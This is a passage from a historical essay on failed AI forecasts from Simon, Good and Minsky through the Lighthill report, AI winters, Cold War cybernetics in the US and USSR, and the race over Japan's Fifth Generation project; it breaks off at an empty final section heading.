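Simon's best-known prediction is from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original and found that the surrounding passage is about the jobs people would keep, although the quotation alone sounds like a promise that work would end.

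Simon's argument relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* best at it. If a machine does a clerk's work a hundred times as fast as a person but a plumber's work only twice as fast, and machines are scarce, a business gains most by using machines for the clerical work and people for the plumbing, even though the machines are better at both. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. He expected them to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and spend somewhat more time maintaining the system that did it.

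Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI at all. The context shows that Simon wasn't predicting mass unemployment, but he still made a technical claim, introduced with the word "technologically", that was plainly false in 1980.

The economic half has aged much better. In another essay of 1960, Simon considered whether machines would be managing corporations by 1985. He thought people would retain their greatest advantage in flexible problem solving, in using their senses and hands, and in moving over rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the essay's predictions hold up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI research. Offices computerized calculation and record-keeping long before cleaning robots were on sale. However, comparative advantage only determines which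 jobs people keep, and those jobs may pay badly.

### Good's moving date and Minsky's generation

Muehlhauser traced how Good, who described the intelligence explosion, revised his predicted date several times. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed that someone would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978, then 16 years away. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not before the century ended, and by 1970 he expected one in around 24 years, in 1994, give or take ten years.

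In the 1962 article, Good reasoned that evolution had needed billions of years to produce a human baby, but that our ancestors had been human for only about the last million. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more again. Once people had educated this last machine, it could start the intelligence explosion. Good used the number of neurons in the human cortex to estimate the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way. He gave no comparable argument for 1978, which he offered "for what it is worth".

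Good also admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, he thought, machines would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. Good recognized that the lizard was the hard part, which most of his colleagues missed, but he still put the date far too early.

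Marvin Minsky of MIT gave a vaguer timeline in 1961, when he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 then and died in 2016, before any machine had done so. In 1967 he was bolder and wrote that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's reach. If a generation is thirty years, this should have happened by 1997. The best chess player in the world that year was a machine, but it could do very little besides play chess.

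Some of Minsky's listeners were unconvinced at the time. He and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, argued for optimism at the 1961 panel discussion, where Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no computer expert, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had helped organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College from which most histories date the field, but by 1963 he was writing that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

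### A disputed quotation and a survey

The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within "three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level in a few months.

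Minsky denied saying this. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation made up. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot the article described, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

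These errors show Darrach was unreliable, but they don't prove he invented this particular sentence. Minsky's later account is also uncertain. He remembered sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it is from 1981. The quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence of what Minsky believed, especially when his undisputed statement from 1967 is available.

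In 1977, McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years". That prediction can't be proved wrong before 2477, so it barely counts as a timeline, but McCarthy did say what was missing. He may have been more hopeful earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

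The founders' most quotable remarks are a poor guide to what the rest of the field thought. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) So nearly three-quarters didn't expect such computers before 1992. The largest group expected them after 2022, and their forecast has been the most accurate so far. However, the survey followed several years of disappointment, so it doesn't show how hopeful the same people were in 1960. Most early publications in the field gave no date.

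### Why the optimism seemed reasonable, and why it failed

The founders had watched computers do things that people had always taken as signs of intelligence. In December 1955 Newell and Simon conceived the Logic Theorist, which the memoir *Allen Newell* describes as the first program to solve problems by heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from experience and beat a former Connecticut champion. Another program designed small electric motors to customers' specifications.

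In 1955, computers could do mathematics that had been the work of highly trained people. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, nobody then had much reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Researchers later named this surprise Moravec's paradox: abstract reasoning takes fairly little computation, while seeing and moving take an enormous amount. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop asked for ten people and two months, and predicted a significant advance on at least one problem, such as using language or forming abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues think a fair-minded observer at the time would have found this prediction the most reliable one available.

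That may be a little generous. IBM's 701 computer had about nine kilobytes of memory. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that anyone who expected machines like this to think was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thinking.

Chess encouraged the founders to expect too much from each success. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck later recalled that the young researchers believed anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellectual behaviour. By that reasoning, a program that played legal but poor chess was already some way towards general intelligence. But the researchers might have suspected that chess was a special case, since some brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.

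The early successes also depended on the problems being small. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves in each position. Looking ahead by one move for each side means examining 900 positions. Two moves each means 810,000, and three means 729 million. This rapid growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and because of it a faster computer can look only slightly further ahead. Checkers is easier because players must capture when they can, which leaves fewer moves to consider, and a program could look as many as twenty moves ahead. A chess program had to discard most lines of play without examining them, possibly including the winning one.

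The Logic Theorist's success was also misleading. It had proved most of the 52 theorems it was tried on, but a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without any heuristics. The theorems were evidently easy for a machine, so the Logic Theorist's proofs were weak evidence that it worked as people do.

Machine translation followed a similar course. Researchers built a mechanical dictionary by 1954 and solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones. American agencies spent about $16 million over ten years, and in 1966 an official committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. The government then cancelled its funding for the work. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found MIT's laboratory booming when he visited in 1974, but he said that when he returned a few years later, the simple demonstrations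 had turned out to be only simple demonstrations.

### Dreyfus and the alchemists

Dreyfus had described much of this pattern in a 1965 paper for RAND. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He also wrote that by the researchers' definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on his way to the moon.

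Dreyfus backed his insults with a theory about why the programs stalled. Simon and Newell had recorded a chess player who noticed an undefended rook before starting to work through possible moves. People consider fewer than 100 positions before they move, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking the pieces one at a time. He proposed that a vague awareness of the whole board, at the fringe of attention, had made that corner look interesting.

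He believed that programs also lacked the human abilities to tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental and to tolerate ambiguity. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context is made of other words whose meanings are also uncertain. A program that has to settle each meaning exactly before it can settle any other can't settle any of them, while people make each meaning only as precise as they need to.

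Dreyfus concluded from this that computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, and might make limited progress on complex formal ones such as chess. He called activities without explicit rules, such as using ordinary language, guessing riddles or recognising a distorted pattern, "totally intractable" for digital computers.

Most AI researchers ignored Dreyfus, but Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which Daily Papert reproduces. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, read the 1965 paper and found its objections to the methods of the time largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Both assessments seem fair. Dreyfus was right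 that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off, and that programs built from explicit rules would fail to handle context and ambiguity.

He was wrong about what would follow. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", and that nothing could be done directly towards intelligent machines until someone developed "non-digital automata". Digital computers now do all the things he called intractable. He had even seen how this might be possible. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, but dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. He also quoted Shannon's suggestion of a computer in which no single component has a simple function that anyone could describe. Modern neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following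 a programmer's rules, fit that description quite well, and they run on digital chips.

Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of his day. This defence works for some of the paper, but hardly for its call for non-digital machines. Dreyfus had found limits in a style of programming, but he mistook them for limits of the computer.

### The Lighthill report and the AI winter

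British officials reached a similar verdict in 1973. The Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI funding, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and his survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. The first, advanced automation, tried to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters. The second, computer models of the nervous system, belonged to biology and psychology. The third, building robots, lay between the other two. He counted as a robot any device that mimicked human abilities without doing useful work, including programs that played games or stacked toy blocks. He thought that automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though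 less than researchers had hoped, and that the models had helped psychologists rule out theories that could not work. He found the results in robot-building much more discouraging. He wrote that the engineering needed to coordinate a mechanical eye and hand even as well as an octopus does was "repellingly formidable".

Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. Programs succeeded when they contained a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, as DENDRAL did for working out the structure of chemicals. This undermined the hope of general methods. Yet some respected scientists still told him in letters of 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He suggested comparing such predictions with the results of earlier ones.

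The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the government ended support at all but two universities. Lighthill's own forecasts were also poor. According to the encyclopaedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work in between, which they did not do. He also thought machine recognition of handwriting looked "completely out of reach", but post offices were using it within those 25 years.

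An AI winter is a period in which disappointed expectations reduce interest in AI and funding for it. Many histories date the first one from about 1973, when the American defence research agency also cut its support. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson considered 1975 to 1985 a boom, because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up.

AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI Winter" in 1984, near the height of a new boom. Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. McDermott urged them to prevent an AI winter by disciplining themselves and educating the public, but the market for the new systems collapsed within a few years.

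The boom was in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. The computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders and by 1986 was saving an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 more in development. Sales across the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Governments joined in too, most famously Japan with its Fifth Generation project.

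Muehlhauser concludes that this second wave of hype was mostly about such narrow, saleable programs and not about human-level AI. A collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three were extrapolated from the growth of computing power, not inspired by excitement about expert systems. Muehlhauser warns that its compilers mostly searched among futurists they already knew, so they may have missed others. But magazine articles of the time also support his conclusion. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with a comparison to the Industrial Revolution but was mostly about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Patrick Winston of MIT told the magazine that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another disappointment.

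If Muehlhauser is right, people who say that AI researchers promised human-level machines in both the 1960s and the 1980s are wrong about the 1980s. The expert-systems companies of that decade did promise too much, but they promised a better way to diagnose diseases and fill in order forms.

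## How did each side in the Cold War use the idea of thinking machines?

By the early 1960s, the predictions of Herbert Simon and his colleagues had spread well beyond researchers. An American company built a very popular exhibit around the idea that computers reason as people do. The Soviet Communist Party, whose press had ridiculed the same idea ten years earlier, announced that computers would help build communism.

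### IBM at the World's Fair

The New York World's Fair opened on 22 April 1964 and drew more than 51 million visitors over two years. IBM, which then dominated the computer market in the United States and Western Europe, built an egg-shaped theatre on 45 metal trees. Underneath, its computers recognised handwriting and translated Russian into English, while mechanical figures performed short plays about computer logic. Five hundred seats lifted the audience into the egg for a twelve-minute show on nine screens by the designers Charles and Ray Eames. The show's theme was that computers solve problems the way the human mind does. Machine translation, at least, could not yet do as much as the exhibit suggested.

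In *Imaginary Futures*, the British academic Richard Barbrook (2007) argues that this friendly picture hid the military purpose of IBM's large computers and their effect on office work. He uses "imaginary future" to mean a prediction that makes a present-day product look like the first version of something far better. A mainframe was an expensive calculator, but visitors could see it as an ancestor of Robby the Robot, the loyal servant in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. They could likewise see the fair's rockets as a step toward holidays on the moon, and nuclear reactors as a step toward electricity too cheap to meter. The arms race had driven the development of all three technologies.

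IBM's military business is well documented. In 1952 the company named its 701 computer the Defense Calculator, and only the armed forces and arms manufacturers bought it. The next year IBM won the contract for the computers in SAGE, an air-defence system that tracked Soviet aircraft. It sold a later model to the Air Force for guiding nuclear missiles. The first order for the System/360, the range it was promoting at the fair, came from a maker of fighter planes. IBM mentioned none of this in its pavilion, and the only hint Barbrook finds is that the translating machine translated Russian.

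Barbrook concludes that the exhibit disguised the original reason for developing mainframes, which he gives as "killing large numbers of people". He infers this from what IBM showed and what it left out. But IBM is unlikely to have named a computer the Defense Calculator if it wanted to hide its military customers. Barbrook also reports that IBM sold to businesses from the start, and that a machine it had developed to calculate missile trajectories became its best-selling product in the business market within a few years. IBM may have left out its military work simply because it thought families on a day out didn't want to hear about nuclear war, though they would have learned just as little about that work whatever the reason.

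Barbrook's argument about office work has a similar gap. By the mid-1950s a few engineers with a mainframe could do calculations that had once taken many clerks, and managers bought computers to save that labor and to control their firms more closely. According to Barbrook, the pavilion offered workers a tireless servant and employers a workforce that would never strike, so both could look forward to the same machine. That helps explain the idea's wide appeal, but it can't have kept automation out of public debate, because *The Triple Revolution* had made front-page news a month before the fair opened.

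The case is weakest on how the pavilion affected visitors. Barbrook writes that after seeing it, it was "all too easy to believe that everyone would win". The press and public liked the pavilion, but the review he quotes praised its architecture and design. Barbrook himself went to the fair in June 1964, aged seven, and as an adult he clearly remembered only the giant rockets.

### A quotation without an author

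In *New York Prophecies*, an earlier version of his argument, Barbrook (2004) wrote that IBM had proudly announced that artificial intelligence was about to arrive. He followed this with an unattributed prediction that machines would soon duplicate the abilities of the brain, and that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". A reader would naturally take these for IBM's words, but a footnote in his 2007 book traces them to Simon's *The Shape of Automation* and dates the prediction to 1960.

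It is therefore another of Simon's failed ten-year forecasts, not evidence of what IBM promised. IBM's advertisement for the pavilion is better evidence. In it, the company told visitors that they would see "how computers use your own everyday way of reasoning". This exaggerated what the machines could do, but IBM gave no date and did not promise robots. The company had announced in 1961 that its new laboratories would give priority to artificial intelligence, so its interest went beyond publicity.

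Barbrook also says that Simon predicted firms that would need neither manual nor office workers. That claim is hard to reconcile with Simon's expectation that people would keep some jobs.

Barbrook himself wanted people to think of computers as tools for augmenting human intelligence and creativity, and of networks as a means for workers and citizens to manage their affairs together. Much of this comes from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who in 1948 named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and turns on the heating if it is too low. Wiener thought that organisations also need information to flow in both directions, and that they work badly when they only send orders downwards. He refused to do military research after Hiroshima, and he warned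 that workers who had to compete with automatic machines would be competing with slave labour.

Barbrook argued that a thinking machine suits a hierarchy because it can run a firm from the top, whereas a network suits people who cooperate as equals. But a computer network could also appeal to a central planner, as Soviet officials would find. Barbrook also argued that so many failures should make people deeply sceptical of predictions of thinking machines, but this concerns the predictions' accuracy rather than whom they served.

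### Ridicule in public, imitation in secret

Fourteen years before the fair, a Soviet journalist made a cruder version of Barbrook's argument. Kurek's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* reports that a 1949 directive ordered the press to produce more anti-American propaganda. The press found a target in a January 1950 cover of *Time* magazine, which showed a Harvard computer in military uniform with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?"

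That May, Boris Agapov, the science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, mocked the "sweet dream" of American capitalists. He wrote that they wanted obedient robots to replace class-conscious workers and soldiers who might refuse to fight for their employers. The historian Slava Gerovitch found that Agapov had not read Wiener's book and knew of it only from *Time*, perhaps largely from the cover (*How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, Nautilus, 2015).

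Other writers took the article as a signal from the authorities. Libraries withdrew Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and critics who also had not read it made contradictory charges against it. They called it "idealistic" because it treated information as something other than matter, and "mechanistic" because it compared the brain to a machine. Wiener had warned that computers would devalue the human brain just as earlier machines had devalued the human arm. He meant this as a criticism of capitalism, but one Soviet psychologist concluded that cybernetics was hostile to humanity. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign, which he thinks had much more to do with America than with anything in cybernetics.

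In the same month as the *Time* cover, the Soviet government secretly ordered two teams to build large electronic computers. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, describes scientists caught between two official slogans, "overtake and surpass" Western science and "criticize and destroy" it. In September 1950 Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who ran a computer institute in Moscow, told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and must catch up within five. Soviet laboratories were urgently spending money to match American computers that Soviet newspapers dismissed as a capitalist fantasy. Seven copies of one of the two new machines, the Strela, went into military service, and the Strela was used to help design the hydrogen bomb.

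Soviet engineers avoided trouble by insisting that a computer was only a calculator. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory", and renamed information theory "the statistical theory of electrical signal transmission with noise". The critics of cybernetics accepted the distinction between calculators and thinking machines, and even praised computers as a real achievement. Soviet authors wrote that computers served imperialism in capitalist countries and socialism in socialist ones.

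Military work had priority on computers, which left civilian scientists little time to use them. In 1955 the Academy of Sciences opened a supposedly civilian computing centre, and a commission recommended giving at least 20% of its time to unclassified work. Defence researchers largely ignored the recommendation. A future cosmonaut who worked there recalled that nuclear scientists used the computer by day and rocket designers used it by night, leaving perhaps five minutes for the astronomers.

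IBM would later exhibit its computers without mentioning their military uses, but Soviet officials hid the computers themselves and then worried about how this looked. In 1951 Lavrent'ev complained that a newspaper article made Soviet computing seem ten years out of date, while a government minister complained that the same article revealed too much. Three years later, the deputy director of Lavrent'ev's institute argued in a classified report that denying the existence of Soviet computers was almost like denying that the country had railways.

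### "Machines of communism"

Stalin's death in March 1953 allowed a change of policy, but the people who brought it about had started earlier. In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found a copy of *Cybernetics* in a secret military library and decided it was serious science. Peters says that Kitov and his former teacher, Aleksei Lyapunov, offered an article defending cybernetics to *Problems of Philosophy*, a journal that was publishing attacks on it. Party officials agreed the policy had to change, but not overnight, and asked for public lectures first. The two men also recruited Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician whose work on nuclear weapons made him difficult to denounce.

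The article appeared in August 1955 and drew most of its authority from the practical value of computers. It portrayed Wiener, previously cast as a servant of American capitalism, as one of its sharpest critics. The tone was still anti-American, but the article now presented cybernetics as serving the Soviet side.

The Party had good reasons to want a new promise. Central planning had built heavy industry quickly, but it also produced shortages of some goods and surpluses of others, and growth was slowing. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes science and engineering as the new cultural icons after Stalin. In 1961 the Party's new Programme singled out cybernetics as crucial to building communism, and newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism". According to Barbrook, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised that people would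 live in the new society within two decades. The prediction had a deadline, but it was never very clear what a computer had to do by then.

A serious economic argument lay behind the slogan. In the 1920s the economist Ludwig von Mises had claimed that planners without market prices could not work out the best use for steel, labour or anything else. The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who worked with the Soviet cyberneticians, answered that a computer could now do such calculations for long-term planning, and so perform "tasks which the market never was able to perform". As early as 1954 the computer designer Nikolai Matiukhin had pointed out that American businesses used computers, and argued that a socialist country should go much further and mechanise planning itself.

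The two sides therefore used the same machine to support opposite conclusions. At the World's Fair it was one of many exhibits meant to show that American business was building the future. The Soviets used it to argue that only a planned economy could make full use of what American business had invented.

### Glushkov's network and the ministries

In the autumn of 1959 Kitov proposed a national computer network for civilian use, possibly the first such proposal anywhere. Viktor Glushkov, a leading cybernetician at the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences in Kiev, became the best-known champion of a plan to manage the whole economy through such a network, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. Researchers wanted the network to connect every Soviet enterprise, process economic information as it came in, and calculate the best plan for the country.

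Suppose a tractor factory runs short of steel. In the old system, its manager tells the ministry, waits for new orders, and may meanwhile report that everything is going well. With the network, planners would see the shortage at once. Their computers could find spare steel elsewhere and change the targets of every farm and factory that was expecting a tractor.

A planner can only do this if the factory's figures are accurate and its ministry agrees to share them. Gerovitch writes in his Nautilus essay that the industrial ministries were like separate fiefdoms and did not want to give up their information or their power to make decisions. They could hardly oppose computers, which the Party had declared essential to communism, so each ministry built its own information system that could not exchange data with the others. The government's enormous effort to computerise management in the 1970s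 left the old chain of command in place.

Technical backwardness does not fully explain the failure of Glushkov's network. Gerovitch (2008) points out that the Soviet nuclear and space programmes overcame much harder technical problems. The committees in charge of nuclear weapons and missiles had almost unlimited money and could take people and materials from any part of the economy. Glushkov's network depended on honest reports from thousands of officials, which were much harder to obtain than materials. Many of those officials had reason to lie, since they could be punished for reporting poor results and rewarded for reporting good ones.

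The new systems produced a lot of paperwork. The number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion, or 3,000 for every citizen, by the mid-1980s. Computers may not account for the whole increase, but they did not bring the simpler management their advocates had promised. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron.

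A Soviet joke of the time put the Party's timeline to a thinking machine. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev asks a new artificial intelligence when the country will have built communism, and it answers, "In 17 miles." A technician finds nothing wrong with the machine. Brezhnev himself had said that every five-year plan was one step towards communism. (At that pace, 17 miles would take roughly 180,000 years.)

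### The alarm in Washington

In the early 1960s, CIA analysts feared that the national network the Soviets were planning would make the Soviet government much more powerful. One of them, John Ford, spoke of a "cybernetics gap", which Barbrook compares with John F. Kennedy's false claims about a "missile gap" in the 1960 election campaign. The analysts took their worries to the Kennedy administration.

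In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to the president, wrote a memo predicting that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He warned that by 1970 it might have a radically new production technology, with "self-teaching computers" automatically controlling whole groups of industries. The US government then set up an expert panel to investigate the Soviet cybernetic threat. This was sensible, because the memo relied on Soviet ambitions rather than evidence of working systems. Gerovitch suggests that Schlesinger may not have realised how far Soviet officials were using cybernetics to protect their existing hierarchies.

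The self-teaching computers that Schlesinger attributed to Soviet planners may also have owed more to American predictions than to Soviet ones. Simon and his colleagues were promising such machines in the United States, while Barbrook says the leading Soviet cyberneticians dismissed artificial intelligence as science fiction and were more interested in networks.

Barbrook goes further, claiming that the CIA's warnings led Washington to order ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to invent a computer network before the Soviet Union did. ARPA's network, a forerunner of the internet, connected its first four sites in 1969. The warnings may well have made the money easier to get. But Barbrook also reports that an important part of the research was justified in a funding application on the more ordinary grounds that ARPA's laboratories could save effort by sharing their computers, so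 fear of a rival was at most one reason among several.

Gerovitch (2009), in *Ruling the World*, calls the history of cybernetics "the history of a misunderstanding in the Cold War". Soviet writers rejected cybernetics because Americans were enthusiastic about it, and Americans grew suspicious of it once Soviet scientists became enthusiastic too. American engineers kept using its ideas in narrow research projects but rejected the name. Soviet leaders made its grand vision official doctrine, but the practical projects failed.

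Each side also tended to treat the other's publicity as a description of what it could do. Agapov read a magazine cover as the war plan of American capitalism, and Schlesinger treated the Party's enthusiasm as a sign of what Soviet factories would soon be like. These fears were useful to people who wanted money or attention for computing at home, as Lavrent'ev did when he told his institute how far ahead the Americans were. The American lead he described was real, since the United States had 11 large digital computers running in 1952, when the Soviet Union was still building its first three.

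The date in Schlesinger's memo, 1970, was also the year by which Simon had predicted in 1960 that machines would match the brain. No machine had done so by then, and the Soviet ministries were about to install computer systems that could not communicate with one another.

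## How have predictions of powerful AI been used to argue for a national race?

Arthur Schlesinger's 1962 memo about Soviet computers led to a panel of experts. Twenty years later, a similar warning about Japan helped win roughly a billion dollars for computer research in the United States and two billion in Europe. Since 2024, American writers and officials have made the same kind of argument about China.

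### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 the Japanese government told an international conference in Tokyo that it would spend ten years developing a "fifth generation" of computers. Engineers had defined earlier generations mostly by their components, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips, but the fifth would be defined by what it could do. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) describes a plan for machines that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, draw inferences and make decisions. The government planned to spend about $450 million and expected industry to match or double that. Work began in 1982 at ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo.

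ICOT chose logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Suppose the facts are that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, and the rule is that a parent's mother is a grandmother. The computer can then answer that Anna is Clara's grandmother without step-by-step instructions for finding the answer. Expert knowledge of medicine or law would require many such rules, so the researchers also wanted a machine with 1,000 processors working in parallel.

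Edward Feigenbaum, who led one of the main American groups building expert systems, had advised the Japanese planners. He and the science writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about the project in a 1983 book, a version of which appeared in a magazine the next year. They argued that the wealth of nations had depended on land, labour and capital but would now depend on knowledge. Machines that reason would make professionals many times more productive, and the goods those professionals designed would be so much better that Japan could dominate ordinary markets too. They said that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business, and that the United States had no plan even though it had invented the technology.

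Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the world stood "before a singularity", and that machine intelligence would be faster, deeper and better than human intelligence. They concluded, "We can decide when we shall participate, not if." *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports that their book warned that America might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" and called a large national project essential to defence.

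Feigenbaum and McCorduck saw something much more modest at ICOT in August 1982. Forty researchers, nearly all under 35, sat at long tables in one room with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals to a larger machine elsewhere. Some came from companies that expected the project to embarrass Japan. When the hardware team showed the director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, a two-year schedule that they already thought reckless, he angrily told them to do it in a year and a half. Feigenbaum and McCorduck admired his force of will, but a schedule that depends on it is weak evidence of when the machine will work.

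### The money that followed

American companies, eventually 13 of them, formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to do joint research in Austin, Texas. Britain started the Alvey programme, which Garvey puts at $500 million. The Defense Department's research agency, by now called DARPA, launched Strategic Computing, and the European Community followed with ESPRIT, at $1.5 billion over five years.

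Garvey considers Feigenbaum largely responsible. Feigenbaum had praised the Japanese project in a keynote speech at the Tokyo conference and called for more international collaboration. He then went home and toured American computer science departments to warn them about it. In Garvey's view, AI researchers had broken so many promises that new ones no longer brought in money, so Feigenbaum used a threat instead. That may be too cynical, since Feigenbaum paid for the tour himself and probably believed at least part of what he was saying. Companies founded MCC in 1982, and the committee behind the Alvey programme reported that year, both before the book appeared. They were responding to Japan's announcement and perhaps to Feigenbaum's lectures.

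DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) gave military reasons for developing new machines, and its executive summary does not mention Japan. It told the story of a radar that was supposed to track any aircraft. The enemy sent planes in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon, and the radar hovered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all. Programmers at home needed several days to fix it. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot, and it chose three initial projects: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help command a group of warships. It estimated the cost at $600 million over five years.

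DARPA invoked competition with Japan when it had to win support for its Strategic Computing programme. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme, describes how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied it both to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japanese technology. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. Nobody can say how much of that money it would have received without Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, but Cooper evidently thought the Japanese challenge would help him get funding.

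AI received only 13% of the first year's $49.1 million budget, while microelectronics received about 30% and shared facilities 23%. According to Roland, this was because good work on chips was already under way, while AI needed more planning. Expert systems, Feigenbaum's speciality, received a single contract.

### McCarthy's objections

The AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had visited ICOT, reviewed the book for the magazine *Reason* in 1983. He thought that building parallel machines for logic programming was a straightforward engineering job and would succeed. He was less confident about the larger goals, because the project's name for its aim, "knowledge information processing", committed nobody to any particular performance. Some of those goals, such as giving machines common sense, also needed scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled. Common sense was McCarthy's field, so he asked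 who at ICOT was working on it and learned that no one was.

McCarthy also complained of "apocalyptic language" that implied only one country's computer industry could survive. He pointed out that forty engineers were a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. He thought journalists had tired of the energy crisis and wanted something else to be alarmed about.

McCarthy's most useful objection was to the idea of a national project. People who want a national technology project usually cite Apollo, the programme that put Americans on the moon. McCarthy replied that Apollo had a fairly precise plan from the start and did not depend on new science, so its managers could safely cut everything outside the plan. If nobody knows which research will matter, managers who do the same will cut the wrong things. In 1960, for example, the government turned down the approach behind modern integrated circuits.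 McCarthy preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for money. That system suited professors like him very well, but his self-interest does not weaken his point about Apollo.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was harsher in *The Computer in Your Future* (The New York Review of Books, 1983). According to Garvey, he observed that if one believed Simon and Newell, American machines had been close to doing all these things 25 years earlier.

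### What the projects delivered

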